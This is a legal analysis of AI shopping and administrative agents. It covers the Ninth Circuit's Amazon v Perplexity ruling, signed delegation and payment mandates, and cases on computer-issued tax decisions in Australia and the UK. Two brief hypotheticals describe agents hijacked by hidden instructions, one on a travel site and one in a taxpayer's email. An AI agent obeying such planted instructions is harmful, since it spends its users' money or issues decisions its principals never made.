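4. The Assistant follows the instructions in the user's browser, which exchanges data with Amazon.

On this account, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The appeal judges found the clearest explanation in a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and four other organisations. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon answered that the Assistant does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper.

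Both descriptions are partly right. The user's computer requests a particular stroller's page, but Perplexity's servers send the instruction to open it, and the user may not have chosen the page or the stroller.

### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or CFAA, a 1986 statute that makes hacking a crime and allows victims to sue. Under the provision Amazon used, a claimant must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information by doing so. The claimant must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon made a parallel claim under a Californian statute.

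On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorisation. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained. Three judges of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

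Chesney followed Facebook v Power Ventures, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision against a company that had collected users' social media data in one place. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the principle as the platform's right to withdraw a third party's access even if the user consents. On that view, a user who authorises an agent to use an Amazon account cannot give Perplexity permission to enter Amazon's computers.

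### Why the court held that the user accessed Amazon

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the case could be seen as the user giving Perplexity a key and Perplexity entering Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Both remarks appear in a news report on Stockopedia.

The court vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026 without adopting the key analogy. In an opinion by Judge Milan Smith, it found that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which the judges read as meaning a person. They wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also relied on a Supreme Court decision that defined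 access as entering a computer system or part of one. They concluded that the user entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not enter them just by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

Even if the Assistant is a tool, a court could have found that Perplexity was using it too, because Perplexity built it and supplies its navigation instructions. The outcome therefore depended largely on the route the messages took. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out directly on Facebook's platform, whereas Perplexity's communications with Amazon passed through the user's computer.

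The judges also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read truly ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's theory would expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access, which they thought Congress was unlikely to have intended. The Californian claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. The state statute defines access more broadly, but liability still depends on which person gained access or caused it.

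Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the judges thought users would blame the Assistant for a worse shopping experience because they had chosen to use it. This reasoning concerned Amazon's reputation, and the court did not decide who must pay for a bad purchase.

### A narrow ruling

The court was reviewing a preliminary injunction, so it assessed Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far and did not finally decide the claim. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort. ZwillGen notes that the court also did not decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation.

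The result could be different for an agent that runs in a browser on the provider's servers, as many do, because it might contact Amazon without going through the user's computer. Cooley expects these agents, and agents over which the provider has more control, to carry more legal risk. A user who asks for a stroller may not notice where the agent's browser runs. But if a court used the same test to decide who made a contract, the buyer's obligations could depend on it.

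The decision gives little support for such a test in contract law. The court interpreted "access" in hacking statutes and did not decide whether an order the Assistant places is the user's order. UETA leaves that question to existing law, and article 7 of the UN Model Law attributes the order to the person who uses the system to place it.

### What the tool label means for the user

The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service "for its users". Amazon may therefore have a contract claim against customers who use an agent that its terms forbid. Eric Goldman, a law professor, asks in comments on McCarthy's post what other claims users might face. He sees a dilemma, because websites have good reasons to exclude some visitors, but people could incur serious liability by accident if they had to check every site's terms before visiting.

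The risk is greater when the user did not choose the act. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest stroller online without naming a shop, and the agent goes to Amazon. Under the court's reasoning, the agent cannot access Amazon within the meaning of the statute because it is not a person, and its provider did not access Amazon if the messages went through the user's computer. But the user may never have intended to visit Amazon either, so it may be that nobody *intentionally* accessed the site.

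That gap is tolerable in a criminal statute, where it means that nobody is liable. It causes more trouble in contract law because, if the agent orders the stroller, either the user must pay or Amazon must take it back. Calling the agent a tool, as DeMott's account of AI agents does, puts the cost on the user. This is often fair to sellers, but the label doesn't explain why the user should pay for a choice that the provider's model made. The better reasons are that the user chose to deploy the agent and that the seller could not see its instructions.

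Goldman compares the case with Cablevision, in which a court held that customers of a remote recording service made the copies because they pressed the button. A Comet user only starts the task, and the Assistant carries out the remaining steps. Goldman also cites a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets and, in his reading, helped them operate it. Judges may therefore look more closely at how much a provider does for its users, and may treat the provider as the one who acted if it does enough.

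### Developments since August

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. Amazon argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents", as quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. On 10 September, the court rejected the request and left the August ruling in place.

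Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The accusation is unproven, but if Amazon showed that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis.

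The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a personal agent from Meta. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent's continued access violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods. Constantin observes that both of Amazon's moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law, an option the footnote left open.

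### Signed permission for an agent

Amazon's complaints about both products concern identification. A shop cannot easily tell whether a request from a customer's account came from the customer or an agent, and the login does not show what the customer wanted the agent to do. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy that builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one service through another and give an app limited access without sharing a password.

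Their system uses three digital credentials, called tokens. An identity provider, such as the company behind a "log in with" button, issues a token that confirms the user's identity. A second token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The user then signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and for how long.

The user's device computes the cryptographic signature from the text and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes a spending limit from $300 to $3,000 after signing, the check fails. A merchant that receives the tokens can verify the signatures, confirm that the permission is still in force, and compare the agent's request with the permission's scope.

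The scope of an agent's authority is difficult to specify because people give instructions in ordinary language, while a merchant's computer needs rules it can apply. South and colleagues suggest translating the instructions into structured permissions. This works well for "spend no more than $300" but badly for "find something my sister would like". If a language model does the translating, it may also get the limit wrong, and the user would then sign the incorrect permissions.

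Authenticated delegation would not have ended the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. Amazon would have known from the credentials that a customer had authorised the Assistant, but could still have refused to deal with it. Agent providers may avoid such credentials because an identified agent is easier to block.

### Payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first published in September 2025, applies a similar idea to purchases. Its signed records, called mandates, work differently depending on whether the user is there to approve the purchase.

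If the user is present, the agent finds the goods and the merchant prepares a cart mandate listing the exact items and the price. The merchant signs it first, committing to the offer. The user then checks the cart and signs on a trusted device. Because the user has approved this particular purchase, the main point left to dispute is whether they read the screen.

If the user will be absent, they sign an intent mandate in advance. It describes the purchase in ordinary language and sets an expiry time. It can also name permitted merchants or products, and require the goods to be refundable. The merchant checks the signature and the expiry time, and considers whether its offer fits the description. If it is unsure, it can require the user to come back and confirm.

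A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present. They can use it to assess fraud risk, and as evidence if the user later disputes the charge.

The intent mandate is the more important record for acts the user didn't specify, because nobody approves the final cart. It replaces a private instruction with one the merchant can read. A merchant that has received a mandate with a $100 limit can hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent could spend $250.

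### A holiday under $3,000

Suppose a user signs an intent mandate for "a week in Lisbon in May, flights and hotel, under $3,000 in total". The agent books a hotel for $1,600. It then finds a refundable fare at $1,390 and a non-refundable one at $1,140, either of which would keep the total under the limit. The agent buys the non-refundable one. In April, the user falls ill and asks for the money back.

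The mandate is good evidence that this permission was signed with the user's key, has not been altered, and had not expired. With the airline's signed cart, it also shows that the agent bought a flight to Lisbon in May at a price below the limit. The user cannot plausibly deny that the agent had permission to book flights.

Proving which terms the agent accepted is a separate problem, which the Legal Context Protocol of June 2026 addresses by logging them. Websites change their terms, so the version online in April may differ from the one the agent saw. Here the log could show that the fare was non-refundable when the agent accepted it. The airline could not then rely on later wording, and the user would find it hard to claim that the agent had bought a flexible ticket.

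Neither record settles whether the user authorised the agent to give up the right to a refund. The airline will argue that "under $3,000" leaves the type of fare to the agent, and that cheap fares are usually non-refundable. The user will reply that saving $250 was not worth the risk of losing $1,140, and that a sensible human assistant would have asked. A court would have to interpret the instruction, as it would for any agent whose actual authority is unclear. The user would probably lose against the airline on either theory, because the ticket is an ordinary one within the stated limit and the airline had no reason to suspect that the agent lacked authority.

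The result could change if the user had selected AP2's option requiring refundable purchases. If the airline received that mandate and sold a non-refundable ticket anyway, it should have known that the agent was exceeding its instructions. The user could argue that the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority, or rely on article 8 of the UN Model Law where a state has enacted it. An airline might conversely argue that a user who left the option off had accepted a non-refundable fare, but this argument is weak if the shopping app never showed the user the option.

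Even the $3,000 limit is hard to enforce, because a seller may not know what the agent has spent elsewhere. If the hotel had cost $2,500, the $1,140 flight would have taken the total to $3,640, yet each seller could have found its own sale within the limit. Someone, perhaps the payment provider, would have to keep a running total and block the second purchase.

The records also don't show why the agent chose the cheaper fare. It may have weighed the price sensibly, misread the fare conditions, or followed instructions that a stranger had hidden on a travel site. A hijacked agent can still present a genuine mandate, and the purchase will pass the merchant's checks if it is within the limits. To recover the loss from the agent's provider, the user would need other evidence, such as the agent's log, and a legal ground for the claim.

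### A legal entity for agents

Signed records are meant for agents that act for a person or company. A Delaware proposal of July 2026 would go further and provide a legal entity for autonomous agents. A legal entity, such as a company, can normally own property, make contracts in its own name and be sued.

The main argument for such an entity is that it could give the seller a definite party to the contract. If the Lisbon holiday went wrong, the airline could claim against the entity's funds without first proving whether the user, deployer or developer was responsible. Separate funds could also protect a user whose agent spent far more than expected. Such an entity would be most useful for agents that trade continuously for several people, where it is hard to identify one user behind each deal.

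The main objection is that this protection would let a deployer put a risky agent into an entity with $500 in its account, keep the profits from its good bargains and leave sellers with the losses from its bad ones. Compulsory insurance or a minimum reserve would reduce the problem, but somebody would have to set the amount for software whose range of behaviour is unknown. Companies might also use such entities to disclaim responsibility for their own sales agents. The tribunal in Moffatt found it remarkable to treat Air Canada's chatbot as a separate legal entity, but a statute could give that argument a legal basis.

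An entity would not remove the problem of authority either. A company is not bound by everything its employees do, and a court would still need a rule to decide which of the software's outputs counted as the entity's acts. Chopra and White's approach deals with authority without making the program a legal person, which is a simpler change for ordinary shopping.

### Compulsory registration

A preprint of November 2026 proposes compulsory registration of AI agents. The case for this is strongest where people harmed by an agent, such as someone who receives a fraudulent order or whose website it damages, cannot sue because they have no way to find out who deployed it. A register could connect the agent to a responsible person, and a duty to register would cover providers that prefer to stay anonymous. Perplexity's refusal to label the Assistant suggests that voluntary credentials do not help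 much with those providers.

Registering agents would be difficult in practice. A user can start an agent in seconds, copy it a hundred times and delete the copies an hour later, so the law would have to define what counts as one agent. The provider may also replace the model while the registered name stays the same. Honest businesses would pay to keep their entries current, while fraudsters and people running open-weight models on their own computers could ignore the duty. A rule limited to commercial providers would be easier to enforce but would miss many of the agents that are hardest to trace.

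Registration could also strengthen large platforms. Amazon wanted Perplexity to identify its agent so that Amazon could block it, and a compulsory identifier would make blocking easier across the web. Blocking may be justified when an agent mishandles passwords, but it is harder to justify when an agent only finds lower prices elsewhere. Legislators who required agents to identify themselves would therefore also need to decide when a shop may block them.

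## Pintarich: a tax letter without a decision behind it

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia held by two judges to one that a computer-generated letter from the Australian Taxation Office did not waive the interest a taxpayer owed, because no official had decided to waive it. A business, by contrast, can rarely escape a clear offer it sent to a customer by proving that no employee had thought about the terms.

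### The letter of 8 December 2014

Joseph Pintarich filed his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 late. In November 2014, the tax office sent him a statement of account for $1,156,787.72, made up of about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in late-payment interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. The statute allows a waiver if, for example, the Commissioner of Taxation is satisfied that special circumstances make it fair and reasonable. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart.

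Pintarich and Celantano spoke by phone in early December but understood their agreement differently. Celantano noted that the office required full payment of the tax "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February 2015, "it will all be over and done with". He asked for the terms in writing to take to his bank.

Celantano entered some information into a template for bulk letters, and the office's system produced and sent a letter in the name of a Deputy Commissioner. The letter stated that the office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 if it was paid by 30 January 2015, and described this "payout figure" as including estimated interest up to that date. The sum was about $17,000 more than the tax alone. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out, and at trial he could not explain how the sentence about interest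 had got into it.

Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money and paid on time. In February, Celantano told the accountant that the office was still reviewing the request to waive the interest. The office later wrote that it had sent the December letter in error, and in May 2016 it waived only part of the interest.

Pintarich argued that the Deputy Commissioner had used the power to waive interest in December 2014 and could not use it again to reach a worse result. Both sides accepted that a decision in 2014 would defeat the one in 2016. The trial judge read the lump sum in the letter as covering only the tax and the interest that would build up before the payment date. All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that the office would accept the lump sum in full discharge of the tax and the interest, but they disagreed about whether sending it amounted to a decision.

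### A conclusion and an outward act

For the majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, a decision to waive interest requires that someone with the power to decide reach a conclusion through a mental process and that an outward act express it.

The majority took the test from Semunigus, a refugee case in which new arguments reached a tribunal just after one of its members had signed a decision and handed it to staff. Nobody doubted that the member had made up his mind, so the dispute was about the outward act. The majority in Pintarich accepted that the test might not suit every issue, but saw no reason to exempt waivers of interest from it.

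The letter was an outward act, but it failed the first requirement. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich until 30 January to pay. He had reached no conclusion about the interest, and no other officer had considered it. He did not think he could waive so much, because an internal policy limited officers at his level to $75,000. In law, his authority had no limit, but he never meant to use it to waive the interest. The wine merchant's buyer who overspent had the opposite problem, because the buyer meant to place the order but lacked the authority.

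The statute gives this reasoning some support. Parliament allowed the Commissioner to give up public money only after being satisfied of certain matters, and nobody had considered any of them. The majority mentioned this point but did not need to rely on it.

They also accepted that the result might seem unfair and could make official letters less reliable. But they considered the situation unusual, and said an agency would normally need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, doubts that such cases will stay rare, and cites a 2017 list of 29 provisions that let computers make decisions for federal agencies. The list does not quite prove the point, because such provisions largely remove the problem that arose in Pintarich. The number of letters agencies generate without such a provision matters more,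 and the list does not include it.

In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. Huggins reports that a tax office commissioner then told senators that the office would take steps to make its automated letters reliable.

### What the recipient could see

Justice Kerr (not the Lord Kerr of the Adams case) dissented. His test was whether the letter arose from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision, and he answered yes to both. Celantano was doing his ordinary job with full authority, and Pintarich had no warning that the letter was a mistake.

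Justice Kerr compared the letter to one that an officer dictates, a typist gets wrong and the officer signs without checking. He thought the officer could not later call that letter "not a decision" by explaining what he had meant. A court order is a decision even if a slip makes it differ from what the judge intended, although the court may have a separate procedure for correcting it. By contrast, people could safely ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher, who has no authority to issue one.

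He also found it artificial for the office to treat the payment deadline in the letter as its decision while disowning the part about interest. And he worried about the bank, which might not have lent the money if it hadn't seen the letter.

He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". Government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, and in commerce, he observed, "Machines make contracts with machines." He therefore thought it a mistake to require that every decision be made the way people usually decide.

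Justice Kerr is more persuasive about who should bear the risk. The office chose the template and could have read the letter, whereas Pintarich could not have known what Celantano was thinking. But the dissent protects recipients less than it first appears to, because a decision can exist and still be legally defective, and an agency may sometimes treat a seriously defective decision as void and decide again. The Deputy Commissioner chose not to argue this. If he had, the court would have had to consider, on much the same evidence, whether an officer could validly waive $335,000 without addressing the statutory conditions.

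### The same letter from a private lender

If a finance company's clerk made Celantano's mistake and sent a borrower the same letter, the clerk's private conclusion would not matter under the objective test. A reasonable borrower would read the letter as an offer to close the account for $839,115.43, and would accept it by paying. Quoine's customers made contracts with B2C2 even though nobody on either side knew about the trades at the time.

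The company could reply that the borrower knew of the mistake. The tax office sent Pintarich three more statements between the letter and his payment, and the first, dated 11 December, put the total debt at $1,166,902. But a borrower who received such a statement could reasonably think the balance would fall to zero once he paid the agreed sum.

A second reply is that the borrower gave nothing in return. Common-law courts have traditionally held that paying part of a debt already due does not make a promise to forgive the rest binding. The borrower would then turn to estoppel, a doctrine that can stop people from going back on their word when someone else has relied on it and would suffer as a result. A borrower who had taken out a new loan because of the letter would have a good case. The company would probably have to honour the letter, though perhaps not as a contract.

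Pintarich tried to add claims in contract and estoppel after the appeal judges raised the possibility. All three judges refused to allow them, because the tax office might have called different evidence if he had made those claims at trial. Justice Kerr thought the claims had some potential merit. They would still have been difficult to win, since Australian courts are reluctant to use estoppel to stop an official from exercising a statutory power.

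One reason to treat the two letters differently is that a company can give away its own money by accident, but an official may give up public money only on the conditions that Parliament has set. That justifies letting the office reconsider the interest, but not leaving the taxpayer with the cost of a loan he took out because of the office's error. Compensation like Moffatt's would have dealt with that loss more directly.

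### Statutes that treat a computer's output as a decision

Australia usually deals with the missing mental process by enacting a deeming provision, a clause that treats a computer's output as the decision of an official or body. Justice Kerr cited one, section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) runs the public register of business names that the Act concerns.

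Section 66 of the Act, in the October 2024 text on the Federal Register of Legislation (2024), allows ASIC to arrange for computer programs "under ASIC's control" to make almost any decision that ASIC may make. A decision made by a program "is taken to be a decision made by ASIC". So if the program refuses to register a name, ASIC has refused it, even if no employee saw the application.

Section 66 does not itself let an official correct the program's decision, so correction mostly depends on somebody asking for it. A refused applicant has 28 days to request an internal review, in which ASIC can confirm, change or replace the decision. Section 66 bars ASIC from using a program to decide this review, so a person has to look at the case. The applicant can then go to a tribunal. If the program wrongly accepts a name, a business that faces a real risk of substantial harm from the registration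 has 15 months to ask for a review.

Parliament wrote a wider power of correction into another part of the Act, section 62F. It covers decisions that the Registrar, a separate office-holder, makes with a computer's assistance. The Registrar may replace such a decision if satisfied that it is incorrect, without waiting for anyone to apply.

Section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 covers far more serious matters. According to the immigration department's answer in the Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012), the section allows the Minister to "arrange for the use, under the Minister's control, of computer programs" to make decisions, exercise powers and take other steps under migration law. LSJ's *Computer says no* explains that the law treats the Minister as having made the program's decision or exercised the power.

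The Department of Home Affairs' *FOI Request* indicates that a separate section, 495B, lets the Minister correct a decision by substituting a different one. Both sections date from 2001 and were still in the Act in June 2026, according to the Federal Register of Legislation (2026).

The immigration department uses less of this power than the statute appears to give it. In The Koala News' *Home Affairs confirms computer-assisted processing used in student visa system*, the department explains that its systems can grant some visas but that a human officer makes every refusal. This division is sensible because a wrongful refusal may force someone to leave the country, while someone who wrongly receives a visa has no reason to complain. But section 495A, as these accounts describe it, would not stop the department from changing this practice.

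Federal drafters now treat a deeming provision as the normal way to automate a decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for departments that want new legislation, advises that a system needs express statutory authority before it can make an administrative decision. It says the statute should also name a minister, a senior official or the agency itself as the one taken to have made the decision. It recommends that departments get special advice before automating decisions that involve discretion, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person to hold a licence. The note has no legal force, but it is consistent with the majority's view in Pintarich that an official letter does not become a decision just because a computer produced it.

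### If an LLM agent had written the letter

Suppose the tax office replaces the template with an LLM agent that reads requests, settles payment terms and writes to taxpayers. The agent sends Pintarich the same letter, and no deeming provision applies. On the majority's test, the letter does not waive the interest, because neither the Deputy Commissioner nor a delegate reached a conclusion about waiving it. That would be true even if the agent's log contained three pages weighing Pintarich's divorce against his delay, which is more consideration than Celantano had given the question by then.

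A rule-based program has a better chance of passing the test. If a Deputy Commissioner decides to waive interest below $200 for first-time late payers, and a program applies that rule, the office can argue that an official reached the conclusion in advance for every such case. This argument resembles the one in Quoine, where the majority looked back to the programmer's reasons. It could face the separate objection that a fixed rule has displaced the official's discretion. An instruction to an LLM agent to "reach sensible payment arrangements" contains no conclusion about anyone's interest.

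Putting an officer in charge of sending the letters would solve the problem only if the officer read them and reached their own conclusion. Celantano caused his letter to go out, but that was not enough. An officer who approves 200 of the agent's letters in five minutes is in much the same position.

The test can also work against the government. If an agent's letter refused a request, the taxpayer could argue that nobody had refused it and that the office still owed an answer. But only the office knows which letters no officer considered, so it could disown an expensive waiver and say nothing about the other letters. The majority expected that the need for evidence would limit this, but an office that has given the whole task to an agent can easily prove that no officer thought about the case.

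On Justice Kerr's approach, the letter would probably be a decision if the office routinely let the agent answer such requests. That would extend his reasoning, however, which relied partly on Celantano's authority and the fact that Celantano deliberately sent a letter. His approach would not help a taxpayer who hid instructions in an email to make the agent waive the interest, because that taxpayer would know the letter was not a genuine decision and could not claim to have been misled.

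The result is different where a provision like section 66 applies, because the agent's decision then counts as the agency's. The lack of a human conclusion cannot invalidate that decision. Otherwise the provision would have no effect, since no program has a mental process of the kind the majority described.

The provision still covers only decisions, not everything a program prints. Celantano's template only filled in a letter and did not determine what happened to the interest. An LLM agent makes this distinction harder because the same software may both settle the request and write to the taxpayer. If it records a refusal in the taxpayer's account but sends a letter granting the waiver, a court must determine which is the decision. If the court chooses the account entry, the taxpayer is in the same position as Pintarich. An agency can avoid this mismatch by having fixed software write the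 letter from the account entry.

Section 66 and section 495A also require control. ASIC clearly controls a program whose rules its staff wrote. With an LLM agent, ASIC may have chosen the model, written the goal and kept the power to switch the agent off, without choosing any particular result. That is probably enough for control, which more naturally means the power to direct and stop a system than approval of each output. ASIC's position would be weaker if a supplier could replace the model without its consent. An employee who pasted an application into a public chatbot without permission would not be using a program under ASIC's arrangement.

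Discretion is a harder problem. Under section 48 of the Act, ASIC may cancel a registration because the holder failed to provide information, but only if it is satisfied that the failure affects the integrity of the register and is not satisfied that exceptional circumstances excuse it. Section 66 does not exclude this decision, and it treats the program's decision as ASIC's, but it does not expressly treat ASIC as having been satisfied of anything. This gap hardly mattered when programs could only match names and check dates. An LLM agent can read a letter about a bereavement and produce a plausible view on whether the circumstances were exceptional, so an agency may be tempted to let it decide. A court could hold that section 66 also deems ASIC to have been satisfied, since the section would otherwise fail for many of the decisions it appears to cover. The business owner could still challenge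 the cancellation on the usual grounds, for example that it ignored the bereavement.

### Reform after Robodebt

Each deeming provision covers only its own statute, and the provisions differ in what they let officials correct. Pressure for a general law grew after Robodebt, a scheme in which the welfare agency used automated calculations to demand money from benefit recipients, many of whom did not owe it. In 2023, a Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The government agreed that year to do so, according to Brookes's *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*.

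Progress since then has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) describes a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and drew more than 40 submissions. In August 2025, the department was still promising to use the feedback. In April 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, wrote in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) that "nothing has changed" and that new automated tools in aged care and disability support left people little ability to override the computer. In July 2026, the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead development of a framework for federal agencies (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026).

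Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. Agencies would have to assess risks beforehand and explain automated decisions to the people affected, and a person would have to be able to override high-risk systems. The bill is unlikely to pass without government support. Four of the five other bills that OPAX lists for Chaney have dropped off the parliamentary agenda.

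Even if the bill passed, it would not solve the problem in Pintarich. It would regulate automation that other statutes authorise but not create a general power to automate, so an agency without a deeming provision would still need one. The British Parliament has passed such a provision for computer-issued tax notices.

One smaller reform is already scheduled. From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must include key details of their automated decision-making in their privacy policies (HSF Kramer, *What is ADM?*, 2025). A taxpayer may then be able to learn that a computer helps write the tax office's letters, but not whether an official reached the conclusion in a particular letter.

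## British and American tax notices issued by computer

A British taxpayer who misses the filing deadline can receive a penalty that no official has looked at. Under section 8 of the Taxes Management Act 1970, the tax authority can require a return by a notice "given to him by an officer of the Board", which now means an officer of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). Without a valid notice, the taxpayer has no duty to file under that section and cannot owe a penalty for filing late. Because HMRC's computers select the recipients and produce the notices, taxpayers began to ask whether any officer had given them one.

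### Which officer gave the notice?

Some taxpayers won appeals against penalties issued by computer. In Khan Properties (2017), a judge of the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, cancelled a company's penalty because the statute required an authorised officer to impose it and a computer had done so. The next year, the tribunal allowed appeals by two individuals, Rogers and Shaw. Rogers had received three late-filing penalties totalling £1,300, according to Out-Law. That total matches the sum of a fixed £100 penalty, the maximum £900 in daily penalties and the £300 minimum for a return more than six months late.

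The judge expected a named officer to have signed the notice to file, or at least to have clearly given it. HMRC's records contained no officer's name, and its standard letter used "we" where the judge expected an officer to write "I".

HMRC appealed. In the Upper Tribunal's *HMRC v Rogers and Shaw* (2019), the judges held that an officer must have authorised the notice but that nobody need be named in it. A police constable could not require someone to file a tax return, whereas an anonymous HMRC officer could. Four officers gave evidence, which the taxpayers did not challenge, about how the system worked:

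1. A team of officers writes and updates the criteria for deciding who must file.
2. A computer scans HMRC's database for taxpayers who meet the criteria.
3. A few officers check a sample of 200 cases.
4. HMRC sends the digital notices, and a contractor posts the paper ones.

This was enough authority. The judges remarked that officers do not have to post letters themselves, and saw no more difficulty in letting a computer make the selection once officers had set the criteria.

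The test is much easier to meet than the mental process the majority required in Pintarich, because no officer has to think about the particular taxpayer. In Donaldson (2016), the Court of Appeal had already taken a similar approach to the daily penalties, which HMRC must "decide" to charge. It accepted a general decision to charge everyone whose return was three months late.

An LLM agent would be harder to fit into this reasoning. Suppose an officer tells one to send notices to "anyone who probably has untaxed income". The officer has authorised the exercise and supplied a criterion of sorts, but the model decides what "probably" means and who falls within it. To check 200 cases in 2019, the officers only had to confirm that the computer had applied their criteria. Officers checking the agent's work would have to judge each case afresh, and they might disagree with one another as well as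 with the agent.

### Section 103 and its retrospective effect

Parliament responded to the challenges by enacting section 103 of the *Finance Act 2020*. HMRC may now do anything that an officer can do under tax legislation, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". Its acts have the same effect as an officer's, even where the law requires a particular kind of officer. The section's examples include notices to file and the type of penalty in Khan Properties.

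The law treats the section as always having been in force, so it can validate a notice that a computer sent years before Parliament passed the section. It does not apply to taxpayers who had won on this ground before 11 March 2020 and whose victories still stood on that date. The change could remove a winning argument from a taxpayer whose appeal was still pending, though the government presented it as a clarification that would impose no new liabilities.

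Section 103 is broader than HMRC's earlier proposal. In a technical note of October 2019, HMRC described a measure for "certain functions", which it listed. The list in section 103 is only illustrative, and the power extends to "anything" an officer can do. Section 103 also lacks the control requirement and the ban on automated internal reviews found in Australia's section 66.

The wording of section 103 therefore seems to cover decisions that call for judgment as well as those that depend on dates. For example, HMRC can charge up to 30 per cent of the lost tax for a careless error, and an officer can decide whether an error was careless. Read literally, the section lets HMRC make that decision by computer.

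### Marano's £574,422 penalty

Peter Marano's appeal tested the section with much more money at stake than Rogers's £1,300. HMRC sent him a notice to file for the 2012–13 tax year, and he missed the deadline of 31 January 2014. HMRC charged him a £100 penalty, then daily and six-month penalties. The return he tried to file in 2017 was too late to count as one, but HMRC used it to assess his tax at £5,744,219.

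The later penalties depended on that figure. HMRC charged 5 per cent of the tax, or £287,211, because the return was more than six months late. It charged the same again because the return was more than twelve months late, for a total of £574,422. Marano appealed and required HMRC to prove that the notice and penalties met the statutory requirements.

HMRC produced microfiche and computer records showing that the documents had gone out, but no evidence of how any officer had been involved. The First-tier Tribunal nevertheless inferred in April 2020 that officers must have authorised the program. Otherwise, outsiders must have programmed or hacked HMRC's computers, or the computers must have programmed themselves. There was no evidence of hacking, and the tribunal did not find it credible that in 2013 the system was under the control of "some sort of artificial intelligence, capable of deciding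 its own parameters".

This inference was a reasonable guess about 2013, but the Upper Tribunal rejected it in *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HM Revenue and Customs* (2023). The judges considered it either speculation about how the system had been set up or an assumption that HMRC's officers controlled it. The evidence in *Rogers and Shaw* had shown that HMRC outsourced some of the work, so it was not even safe to assume that its own computers had produced the documents. Without section 103, Marano would have won on this point.

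The Upper Tribunal objected to the lack of evidence and did not suggest that an AI might really have sent the notice. But the first tribunal's argument by elimination has also become weaker since 2013, because language models can now write programs and set their own intermediate steps. A tribunal considering a notice from 2026 could not rule out that an AI had sent it merely because the idea sounds incredible.

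The penalties stood because of section 103, which Parliament had passed three months after the first ruling. In *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), heard in the Court of Appeal, Marano's barrister argued that the section only let computers finish the paperwork after an officer had made the decision. He also relied on another statute, which defines "HMRC" as the commissioners and officers together, to argue that an act of HMRC still had to be the act of one of them.

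Lady Justice Asplin, with whom the other two judges agreed, thought this would make the section almost pointless, because officers would only be allowed to do what they could already do. She held that "HMRC" in section 103 means the department itself. HMRC therefore no longer has to prove that an officer was involved, only that the notice was its own. Marano lost because he had not disputed that the notice was HMRC's.

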